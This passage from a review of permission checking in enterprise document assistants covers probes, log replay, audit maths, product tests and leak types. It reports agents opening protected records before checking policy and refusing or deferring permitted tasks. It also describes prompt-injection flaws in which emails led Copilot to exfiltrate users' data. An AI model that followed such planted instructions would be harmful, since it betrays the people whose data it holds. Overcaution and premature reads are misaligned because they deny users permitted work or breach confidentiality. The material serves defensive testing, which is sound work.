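| Arceo and Narsing | Code that checked ownership labels | 0 of 300 cross-tenant probes | Recall fell to 0.002 in a large collection when filtering came after the search |
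| Budigi and Sirigiri | A condition in the database query | 0 of 1,000 queries | Not measured |
| ARBITER, Qwen2.5-14B | A model that read role descriptions | About 9% of queries it should have blocked | About 27% of legitimate queries denied |
| Zhao and Lin, GPT 6.2 Astra | The agent's own judgement | 7.7% of forbidden versions | 31.8% of permitted versions refused or put off |
| Zhao and Lin, Gemini 4 Neon | The agent's own judgement | 34.3% of forbidden versions | 7.3% of permitted versions refused or put off |
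| Kusenberg and Karafilov | A setting that hides files from search | None, because the account had full access | Two searches missed a permitted file, and an agent found it |

Code that compares correct labels does well because it has little to interpret. It can fail when labels are wrong or when a query takes a route that skips the check. The clean tests largely removed both problems by giving every document one correct owner and sending queries through known routes. Leaks returned in the experiments described earlier that involved missing labels or graph searches.

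Most of these researchers also had their own design to support. Arceo and Narsing say that companies in telecommunications, finance and other industries use OGX, but they ran their experiments on synthetic data. Zhao and Lin tested other companies' models, though in simulated workplaces. Kusenberg and Karafilov used a real product, but on a very small scale.

### Tests of products in use

Microsoft, which sells Microsoft 365 Copilot, ran the broadest direct comparison of workplace products. In May 2026 it asked Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise to summarise SharePoint files under different conditions. None of the four could access a file that the user had no permission to open. Microsoft had little reason to exaggerate how well the other three products respected permissions, because its paper warns customers about them.

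The tester also tried Restricted Access Control, a separate setting that limits a whole site to chosen groups. Claude Enterprise told a user outside those groups that it had found the file and gave a high-level summary based on search metadata. The other three products gave no access. Microsoft also notes that ChatGPT and Gemini can work from synchronised copies, which follow the permissions in place at the last synchronisation. The paper does not report the number of trials, and its prompt was a plain request with a link to the file, so the results provide little evidence about persistent attackers.

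*Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), a commentary on an outside security test of Copilot, warns that an attacker who takes over an account can use Copilot to find data faster than before. It recommends controls that include suitable document permissions.

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) covered many more products by checking their documentation. Of 4,626 tools that give AI agents access to stored knowledge, 2,600 (56.2%) had documentation that described no fine-grained access control, such as permissions for individual documents, users or tenants. The share was highest, at 65.3%, among servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Some tools may have controls that their documentation leaves out, so these figures don't show how many tools leak data. But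 a company often can't tell from the documentation whether a tool checks permissions, and has to test it.

Controls that pass a company's first test can also fail later. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that a fault first identified on 21 January 2026 let Copilot summarise confidential emails even where companies had policies to prevent it. Regularly asking Copilot about a canary email labelled confidential could have caught the fault.

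## How do source records and probes work together?

Suppose a fault makes the document assistant use a forbidden document for 0.2% of questions. If employees ask 10,000 questions in a month, the fault affects about 20 answers, and replay can find every one whose record lists the forbidden document. A test with 360 independent denied probes has only a 51% chance of finding the same fault. But replay finds leaks only after people have received the answers, and only if the log correctly records what the system read. Probes can find a fault before it affects any employee, and they don't depend on the log, because the tester can recognise a canary's invented fact in the answer.

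The table compares the two checks on five kinds of failure.

| Failure | Replay | Probes | Which check finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated label after a revocation | Yes, against the repository's permission history | Yes, if the tester sends one before the index updates | Both |
| Unlogged read: the answer has a record, but the record omits a document | No | Yes, if the canary's fact appears in the answer | Probes |
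| Unlogged route: an interface that writes no record at all | No | Yes, if the tester knows about the interface | Probes |
| Rare query that no tester thought of | Yes, once somebody has asked it | Probably not | Replay |
| Wrong permission in the repository | No, because the ACL permits access | Only if the owner supplied the expected result and the canary has the same wrong permission | Usually neither |

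Both checks can miss a leak that requires an unusual question and happens through an unlogged interface. There is no record to replay, and the tester has probably never asked the question.

The same program can score real answers and probes. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models and agents, includes seven checks that read a recorded run together with a versioned snapshot of the collection. One tests whether retrieval stayed within the user's access rights, and another tests whether enough evidence to answer the question reached the final context. Each returns a score or "unknown". The access check suits both real answers and probes. The evidence check requires somebody to list the necessary documents in advance, which is practical for probes but not for thousands of employees' questions.

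For general RAG scores, *AuditKIT* uses the contexts recorded in the run, or those supplied with the test dataset if none were recorded. That fallback would be a mistake in a permission test, because the program would score the passages the tester expected instead of the ones the model received. A missing context in that test should count as "unknown".

### Testing the log with probes

Positive controls, the probes sent from accounts that may read the canary, can test the log as well as the search. Suppose the tester sends 120 of them and the canary's fact appears in all 120 answers. The facts are invented, so the model must have received the canary each time, and the log should contain 120 matching reads. If it contains 114, then

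$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{known reads that the log contains}}{\text{all known reads}}=\frac{114}{120}=95\%$$

With 120 independent queries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 98%. If each set of four wordings counts as one observation, the interval widens to about 81% to 99%.

The tester has to rule out cached answers first. The HR officer and the chief financial officer send the same questions about executive pay, and if the second person gets a cached answer, there is no new read to log. The tester should also match log entries by answer identifier, since they could otherwise mistake another account's read of the same canary for the missing entry.

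A 5% gap does little harm if entries go missing at random. Let c be the completeness and V the number of forbidden reads that really happened. If each entry goes missing independently, the chance that the log contains none of them is

$$P(\text{no violations in the log})=(1-c)^V$$

With c = 95%, this is 5% for a single forbidden read and 0.25% for two, so a log without violations would be strong evidence that the system hasn't leaked repeatedly. Twelve logged violations would suggest a true total of about 12.6 (12/0.95). The calculation fails if the missing entries have something in common, so an auditor who finds no violations should report "no violations in a log that captured 95% of known test reads".

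### Why missing entries may not be random

Half of the 120 controls contain an added instruction. If all six missing entries come from that half, the log is complete for plain questions but only 90% complete for questions with the instruction. This would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time, so the tester should suspect that the instruction's wording affects logging. As in the Copilot logging gap, someone could use such wording on purpose, and the entries an auditor most needs would then be missing from the log.

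The fault that causes an access violation can also keep it out of the log. If the permission service and the log run on the same overloaded server, a timeout may let unchecked passages through and lose the record of them. A test of the log's completeness would miss this problem if it ran when the server load was low.

The code's structure can have a similar effect. Suppose engineers put the logging code inside the function that checks permissions. Every ordinary search calls that function, so ordinary controls show that the log is 100% complete. But if another function opens full documents without calling the permission check, the log omits every leak through that function.

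The tester should therefore send controls through every known route, including requests for full documents, and calculate completeness separately for each. Using only a few controls per route gives an imprecise estimate. Even if the log contains all 20 control reads sent by one route, up to about 14% of all reads by that route could be missing.

Positive controls also test logging only for permitted reads. To test it for forbidden reads, engineers can turn off the filter on an isolated copy of the system. The tester then sends the denied probes and checks whether the log contains every canary that reaches the context. Comparing the log with a gateway's own record of model calls can also reveal missing entries for real questions, but only for calls that go through the gateway.

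### Choosing probes from the records

A tester can use source records to decide where to probe next. Suppose a merger document normally appears in four people's search results a week, and this week it appears in sixty people's. The cause may be harmless, such as a newspaper story about the merger, but the filter still has to keep the document out of the context for anyone in that group who isn't allowed to read it. The tester can send more probes about the merger folder from accounts with the same roles as those people.

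The reason codes that *AGL-1* would store with each permission decision can also help the tester decide what to check. If a new repository produces many denials because of missing permission data, its connector is probably faulty. The tester should then check whether any other component admits the same unlabelled passages. If the system redacted part of a source, the tester can send a probe that asks for the removed fact.

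Some reads were permitted but came close to being denied. *AGL-1* lists time-limited rights among the conditions that retrieval should respect, so an auditor can look for answers that used a document an hour before the user's access expired. The tester can then repeat the question from a test account just after that account's access ends. Access that depends on a single nested group is also worth checking, because one mistake in copying that group would change the result.

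New connectors and recently changed groups need probes even if the records look normal, because there are few real answers to replay yet.

The tester should report results from targeted probes on a separate line. Suppose the regular 360 denied probes find no leaks and 60 extra probes, aimed at a suspicious folder, find six. The pooled rate of 1.4% would depend mostly on how many extra probes the tester chose to send. An interface that writes no records also can't be found through them, so the tester should choose some targets from the engineers' list of interfaces and connectors.

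### From a flagged passage to a repair

Suppose the company runs its first replay in early March, covering the last week of February. The replay flags one passage, part of a staff complaint that the assistant gave to a sales manager. The investigator checks that the permission history is complete and that no temporary permission applied. Engineers save a copy of the index, since the repair will overwrite the evidence, and then remove the complaints repository from the search.

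The index's copy of the permissions allowed the read but the repository's own permission history did not, which suggests that a bad label was the cause. The label gives access to "Managers", a group of four people in the HR repository. A connector that engineers installed on 12 January had wrongly matched that group to a SharePoint group of the same name, whose three hundred members include the sales manager.

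A probe can test this explanation. On an isolated copy, the tester plants two canaries in the complaints repository, one readable only by the "Managers" group and the other only by a group with a unique name. If the sales manager's test account finds only the first, the shared name is the likely cause. If it finds both, the filter may not be working for that repository at all.

Engineers then change the connector so that it stores the repository's name with each group's name. This change fixes only new passages, so they also have to relabel the old ones and clear any cached answers and summaries that used the complaints.

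For the retest, the tester can adapt the Forgetting-by-Design audit (Tavakoli and Sanderson, 2026), which runs probes on a system before and after a revocation. The tester would run the same probes on the saved faulty copy and the repaired system. The sales manager's probes should expose restricted content on the faulty copy, which confirms that the probes still work, but not on the repaired system. The HR officer's probes should succeed on both. This checks that the repair hasn't locked out authorized users, which can easily happen when a repair renames groups.

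Tavakoli and Sanderson also warn that a system can still disclose a fact in an answer after removing the document that contains it or restricting that document's ACL. The tester should therefore check the answers for the complaint's facts and the contexts for its identifier. Other groups that share a name across repositories need the same probes, and one of these probes should stay in the regular test set.

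Finally, the investigator searches for earlier exposure, starting from 12 January, when the fault began. At 10,000 questions a month, this means checking roughly 16,000 answers. Suppose replay finds nine more that contained complaints, for a total of ten. If the log is 95% complete and entries go missing at random, the true total is probably ten or eleven. The investigator should also find out who else received those answers, in group chats or from a cache. If the company deletes its records after 30 days, nobody can replay the answers from January, and the report should describe exposure in that period as unknown.

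Staff complaints contain personal data, so the result of the search can have legal consequences. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Unauthorised access by a colleague can count as a breach. The company therefore can't wait until after the repair and retest to consider whether to notify the regulator.

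### SENTINEL

Nutakki's *SENTINEL* (2026) combines both checks. It controls access during retrieval, enforces privacy rules and supports audit replay, and Nutakki evaluates it with a controlled benchmark of red-team attacks (deliberate attempts to break the rules). According to *Protection Is Not One Event*, the share of cases in which unauthorised material entered the context fell from 3.84% to 0.00%. Leakage of sensitive information in answers fell from 2.91% to 0.04%, and the system blocked 98.6% of the attacks.

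The 0.04% leak rate remains after exposure has fallen to zero. If both rates cover the same queries, unauthorised passages can't explain those leaks. The information may have come from documents the user was allowed to read, from the question itself or from the model's training, or the scoring may have flagged harmless text. These answers would all pass replay, since their records would list only permitted passages, but a probe scored on the answer could catch them.

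Either the 1.4% of attacks that got through did something other than put unauthorised material in the context, or the 0.00% figure comes from a different set of queries.

The starting rate of 3.84% is also low compared with Arceo and Narsing's cross-tenant probes, which leaked 98–100% of the time without permission checks. Most of the queries behind Nutakki's exposure rate were therefore probably not attempts to reach forbidden documents, or the comparison system already blocked many of them. The share of attacks blocked is more relevant to a determined attacker, but it depends on how good the attacks were. *Protection Is Not One Event* lists the percentages without the number of trials, so readers can't calculate an upper bound for the zero.

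Nutakki published the work in the *Journal of Advances in Developmental Research*, which is not an established computer security venue, so publication there is weak evidence that specialists examined the design. A lack of independent testing is a wider problem in this field. The survey found some concern about independence in 109 of its 118 papers, because researchers almost always test their own defences against attacks they implemented themselves.

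The bigger limitation is that the permission data may be wrong. The survey, citing *SENTINEL*, warns that claims of zero leakage usually depend on fragile assumptions, such as perfectly clean permission metadata. In a company with the "Managers" fault, a filter like this would let the staff complaint through, and a replay against the same label would not flag the answer. A harder benchmark would plant wrong labels, replay the answers against the repository's own history, and count how many of the resulting leaks the replay flags.

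### What laws and standards require

Several laws and standards require logging or testing, and these checks could help meet those requirements. Of the five texts in the table, only the list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, explicitly addresses RAG.

| Text | Legal status | Relevant content | Names RAG? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32(1)(d) | EU law on personal data | A process for regularly testing security measures, as appropriate to the risk | No |
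| HIPAA Security Rule, 45 CFR 164.312(b) | US law on electronic health information | Mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems that hold or use such information | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | EU law on high-risk AI systems, applying from December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) | Automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime | No |
| NIST SP 800-53, controls AC-3, AU-12 and CA-8 | Mandatory for most US federal systems, within the baseline that applies; otherwise guidance | Access enforcement, audit records and penetration testing | No |
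| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 | Guidance | The main security risks of applications built on language models | Yes |

The GDPR comes closest to requiring probes. Article 32 calls for regular testing of whether security measures work, but it lets organisations take risk, cost and the state of the art into account. Sending probes to an assistant that can search staff complaints would be a sensible way to meet this duty, though the article doesn't specify a method or frequency.

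The HIPAA rule fits source records better. It applies to US healthcare providers, insurers and similar organisations, and to contractors that handle health information for them. It requires them to record and examine activity, so storing source records without ever reviewing them meets only part of the requirement. A separate provision, 164.308(a)(8), requires periodic evaluations, including after operational changes that affect security. Connecting a new assistant to patient records would probably count as such a change.

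Under the AI Act, an assistant that answers questions about the staff handbook probably isn't high-risk, but a system the company uses to assess job applicants probably is. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Other articles require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would break that rule if its assistant were high-risk.

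NIST, the US standards agency, has security controls that cover access control and both ways of checking it. AC-3 requires a system to enforce approved permissions, AU-12 requires it to generate audit records for events the organisation has selected, and CA-8 requires penetration tests at a frequency the organisation sets. NIST's standard baselines include AC-3 and AU-12 for systems at every impact level, but CA-8 only for high-impact systems. A private company can adopt these controls voluntarily, or a customer can require them by contract.

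OWASP published the current edition of its top 10 list of LLM security risks on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second. The list also includes vector and embedding weaknesses, a category that covers RAG pipelines and vector databases, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The hidden context exposure category covers any context that users aren't meant to see but an attacker can read back.

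The ranking combines practitioners' judgement with evidence from incidents. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity describes this edition as the first to compare the community's ranking with a large body of real incident data. Prompt injection still came first, although Infosecurity Magazine reports relatively few recorded incidents of it. A company can use the list to check that it hasn't overlooked a type of attack, but its own records are a better guide to which repositories and accounts need the most probes.

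## What can leak when every permission check passes?

Even if a month's replay flags nothing and all 360 denied probes pass, the junior analyst may have learned something the company wanted to keep from her. Both checks compare what the assistant read with who may read it. They don't test whether the permission was sensible, where the text went afterwards, whether the task required it, or what she could work out from several documents together.

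### Files that were always open

In a comic video posted on 1 December 2026, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. Brenda is fictional, but *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity as saying he has seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. The quotation is evidence that this happens, but it doesn't show how often, because Bargury gives no count and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents.

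Copilot would not have broken any permission in Brenda's case, because it shows users only what they already have permission to view. But as John explains, permissions are often much wider than they should be. A site may be open to all staff, a file may have a public link, or a group may still have access that nobody has checked for years. Microsoft says this oversharing is one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

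These files used to stay hidden because finding them took effort. An employee who opened one file a minute would need about 167 hours to get through 10,000, which few people would do. Keyword search shortened the work, but the employee still had to suspect that a file existed and guess its words. An assistant that searches by meaning requires neither, as with Brenda, who wasn't looking for layoffs.

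Worry about oversharing seems to be slowing the use of these assistants. CoreView's *66 percent of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the organisations surveyed had delayed or cancelled Copilot because AI might expose confidential SharePoint data. CoreView surveyed 279 people who make decisions about IT, security or infrastructure at organisations using Microsoft 365, 86% of them in the United States. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. A bigger problem is that "delayed or cancelled" covers both short pauses and complete withdrawals. CoreView also uses the announcement to promote a product it sells for finding and correcting SharePoint permissions.

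CoreView reports that 73% of survey respondents worry that AI is already bringing up sensitive information internally. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) instead gives 73% as the share of organisations delaying deployment that named this concern as their reason. These claims differ, but both describe concern about leaks, and neither shows that 73% of companies have had one.

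A tester can catch oversharing with a list of intended readers, kept separately from the ACL. Suppose the executive pay folder is open to all staff, and the analyst's probe finds the planted Larkfield memo. The verdict depends entirely on where the tester got the expected result:

| Source of the expected result | Expected for the analyst | Verdict when the memo reaches the context |
|---|---|---|
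| The folder's ACL | Allow | Pass, counted as a successful positive control |
| The owner's list of intended readers | Deny | Fail |

When the second test fails, replay against the repository's permission history shows whether the assistant ignored the permission or someone set it too widely.

The tester should add some innocent questions to these probes, such as a request for help with next quarter's goals, and look for canaries in the context. Direct questions about a restructuring would show only that an employee can find the plans if she tries, not that she might come across them by accident. A new canary file usually inherits its folder's permissions, so it can expose a mistake made on the folder but not a public link that somebody created for another file in it. An administrator has to list those links and compare them with the intended readers.

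The list of intended readers has to come from someone who knows why the documents exist, such as the head of HR for staff complaints, rather than from the engineer who runs the search. In the earlier example, with four repositories and six roles, the owners make 24 decisions. With the same six roles and 2,000 SharePoint sites, they would make 12,000, and many would probably never finish. In CoreView's survey, 63% of organisations deferred or limited reviews of user access because they took too much time, and 46% struggled to get employees to complete them. Listing intended readers is similar work, so a company should start with the few repositories that could do the most harm.

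The assistant didn't cause the underlying mistake. Anyone could already read the files, so the repair belongs in their permissions. But the company's decision to install the assistant made the mistake more likely to cause harm, because an ordinary question can now expose what few people would ever have noticed. Hiding the files from search, as in the Restricted Content Discovery test, doesn't fix the permissions.

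### Data that leaves through an authorised user

An outsider without an account can also obtain company documents by sending an employee a message that contains instructions for her AI assistant. Since 2025, researchers have disclosed three sets of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allow this.

The first was EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. Aim Security found that an email could make Copilot send out information from a user's earlier chats, even if the user never opened the email. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and repaired it on its own servers. The repair took about five months. According to The Decoder, Microsoft was warned in January 2025 and released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May.

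SearchLeak, disclosed in June 2026, required the victim to click a link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) lists emails, files in SharePoint and OneDrive, and one-time login codes among the data at risk. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three more ways to steal data through Copilot without a click. The team that found EchoLeak, now part of Cato Networks, also found these flaws. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the team reported them between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November.

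| Flaw | What the victim had to do | Data at risk | Known exploitation | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot about a related subject | Earlier chats and other text in the context | None, according to Microsoft | By June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click a link | Emails, files and login codes | No reports | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak | Receive an email, without opening it | Confidential company data | No known thefts | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

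The evidence behind the "known exploitation" entries varies in strength. Microsoft runs the servers, so it could check for signs of EchoLeak before stating that no customers were affected. For the other two flaws, the only evidence is a lack of reports, and a theft that leaves the victim's screen looking normal could easily go unreported.

Like Bob's email to Alice in the earlier example, the attacks worked within the victim's own permissions. The victim may read both the malicious email and the confidential document, so the filter correctly returns "permit" for each, and replaying the checks a month later gives the same result. The harm comes afterwards, when the model follows the email's instructions and the document's text goes to the outsider. On EchoLeak, heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Copilot limited each employee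 to their own data, but this could still include sensitive content.

This leak breaks the rule that everyone who receives an answer must be allowed to read its sources. In a group chat, the application can enforce that rule by checking the list of members. Here, the data reaches the outsider by a route that the application doesn't treat as sending a message, so it has no recipient to check.

Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, names three conditions that make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way for data to get out. Removing any one of them stops the theft. A company could keep outsiders' emails out of conversations that use confidential files, or block the assistant from sending anything to unapproved addresses. Permissions limit only the access to private data, and only partly, since an assistant with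 no private data would be of little use.

Permission checks still limit the damage. An attacker who tricks the analyst's assistant can take only what the analyst may read, not the whole index. Oversharing weakens this protection, because an attack on any one employee can reach every folder open to all staff. This is presumably why ThaiCERT's advice after SearchLeak includes reassessing access permissions, in addition to watching for unusual search links and outgoing connections.

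An ordinary probe would not reveal these flaws, because it tests whether an account can reach a document it shouldn't. To test where data goes, engineers can plant a canary in an isolated copy of the system, let an account read it, and monitor the copy's outgoing traffic for the canary's fact. The test passes only if the fact never leaves the copy, regardless of how the assistant answers.

Source records become useful once somebody has identified a malicious message. Suppose the message reached 300 employees. An investigator can search the records for its identifier and might find it in the contexts of 11 answers. The other documents in those contexts, say 31 of them, are the first to treat as possibly stolen. The list is complete only if the records also cover earlier turns and any files the assistant opened later in the same task. For a flaw like SearchLeak, the stored query could be the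 clue, because the victim would not remember making that search. The investigator still needs network logs to find out which text actually left.

The dates of ReLeak show how long a company may need to keep its records. At least one of the flaws was open for 109 days, from 29 July to 15 November, and it may have been open for much longer before the first report. A company that deleted records after 30 days and read about ReLeak on 3 December could examine only the last 12 of those 109 days.

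The argument that the fault here lies in the flow of data holds up well. If replaying the permission checks turns up no violations, the investigator can set aside the possibility that the assistant retrieved documents the victim wasn't allowed to open, and concentrate on what data left the session.

### Reads the task didn't need

Suppose an HR officer asks the assistant for a colleague's work phone number. The officer is allowed to read the colleague's whole personnel file, so the assistant retrieves all of it, including a note about medical leave. Every permission check passes, but the note, which wasn't needed to answer the question, is now in the model's context and perhaps in a log and on a model provider's servers.

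An ACL can't prevent reads made for the wrong purpose because it doesn't record what a read is for. Zhao and Lin built DEPUTYBENCH, the benchmark of paired office tasks described earlier, partly to measure such reads. Each pair has a permitted version of a task and a forbidden one. To tell which version it has been given, the agent has to find a fact in the company's records, such as whether somebody has given consent, without opening anything it shouldn't.

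In 42 of the 100 tasks, reading can itself be a violation. In 36 of these, the agent must confirm that a condition is met before it opens a record. In four, it must not fetch personal details beyond the stated purpose, and in two, it must not open a sensitive record unrelated to the task. Only these last six closely resemble the phone number case. The other 36 are still relevant because the agent's tools let it open the record even when company policy doesn't.

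| Model | Forbidden versions with a premature read and no other violation (42 tasks) | Permitted work completed (other 58 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 13.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT 6.2 Sol | 22.2% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 81.7% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 82.5% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 35.7% |

Models that made more premature reads did not always complete more work. The two Gemini models read widely and finished most of the work, and the two GPT models read less and finished less, but Claude Opus 5.5 read as freely as the Gemini models and completed about as little as GPT 6.2 Sol. Across all 11 configurations, about four in five premature reads came at the agent's first step. Neon and Carbon requested a protected record before the policy, or at the same time, in about 46% of runs.

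Counting these reads as violations greatly affects the scores. If Zhao and Lin had forgiven every violation that involved only reading, Neon would have passed 92.7% of the pairs instead of 59.3%. They argue that the reads should count because reading a confidential file can't be undone. However, they didn't count an unchecked read if the condition happened to hold, so the rates understate how often agents open records without checking.

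The checklist that raised success on the 12 separate tasks about restricted records was only about sixty words long and didn't reveal whether the conditions were met. When Zhao and Lin supplied the full policy and the deciding facts instead, success was no higher. But the sample is small, and across the full set of 24 tasks, which included these 12, only the gain for the weakest of the four models, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Zhao and Lin also didn't test a general reminder to check authorisation first, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit depends on writing a checklist for each kind of task.

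If the same standard barred a document assistant from all unneeded reads, nearly every answer would break it, because a search that always returns five passages will often return three that the answer doesn't need. The rule is practical only for sensitive material. A company could, for example, keep medical notes in separate files that the assistant opens only on an explicit request, or give it a directory tool that returns only a phone number.

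A probe can also test whether the system retrieves information that the user may read but the request doesn't need. The tester plants an invented employee's file with a phone number and a made-up medical note, asks for the number from the HR officer's account, and checks the context for the note. An ordinary test would accept the note because the officer may read it, so the tester must also specify that this test passes only if the context contains the number without the note.

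Some limits on purpose can be written as permissions. If a policy requires a clinician to be assigned to a patient, as in the medical system described earlier, the filter can enforce that condition and a replay can test it. The reply that purpose is separate from permission therefore holds only for conditions that nobody can state before seeing the question. If the company could have written the condition down in advance, as with consent or assignment, a clean replay against ACLs suggests that the replay tested too little.

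### Facts that no single document contains

The last kind of leak needs no faulty permission, no attacker and no needless read. Suppose Omar's salary is in a restricted HR file. The analyst may read three other documents:

- February's cost report, which gives a monthly payroll of $41,000 for the six people in customer support.
- March's cost report, which gives $49,200 for seven people.
- A staff newsletter that welcomes Omar as the only change to the team.

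If nobody's pay changed in March, Omar earns

$$\$49{,}200-\$41{,}000=\$8{,}200\ \text{a month}$$

or $98,400 a year. The analyst could always have worked this out by hand. An assistant makes it easier, because a question about Omar's pay leads it to collect the relevant pieces and do the subtraction. If someone else on the team got a raise in March, the answer is wrong, which may not make Omar any happier about it.

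Permissions on documents can't express what the company wants here. A filter admits a set of documents C for user u under the rule

$$C\ \text{is permitted}\iff P(u,d)=\text{permit for every } d\in C$$

If the analyst is allowed to read each of the three documents alone, she is allowed to read all three together. The company would like to let her read any two and refuse the third, but it can't do that by setting "permit" or "deny" on each document separately. It could deny her one of the cost reports, but she works in finance and needs them.

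In principle, a rule about combinations of documents could express the restriction. Some firms already have such a rule, which bars consultants who have opened one client's files from opening a competitor's. It works because there are few clients and each file clearly belongs to one of them. But 10,000 ordinary documents form about 167 billion possible groups of three, and nobody can review them all for what they might reveal. The rule would also have to account for everything the analyst already knows, since she could ask about February on Monday and March on Tuesday, and she may have met Omar in person.

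Replay will pass every document in such an answer. A probe can detect the leak if the tester thinks to ask for Omar's salary and scores the answer as well as the context. For the paired test, engineers then remove the restricted HR file from a copy of the index. If the assistant still gives $8,200, the file can't have been the source. The source record shows which three documents were in the context, so their owners can decide what to change.

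The practical remedy is usually to change the documents. The obvious rule, against publishing payroll totals for fewer than five people, would not protect Omar, because the two totals cover six and seven people. Rounding each total to the nearest $10,000 works better. The reports would then show $40,000 and $50,000, and the analyst could conclude only that the team's monthly payroll rose by between $0 and $20,000.
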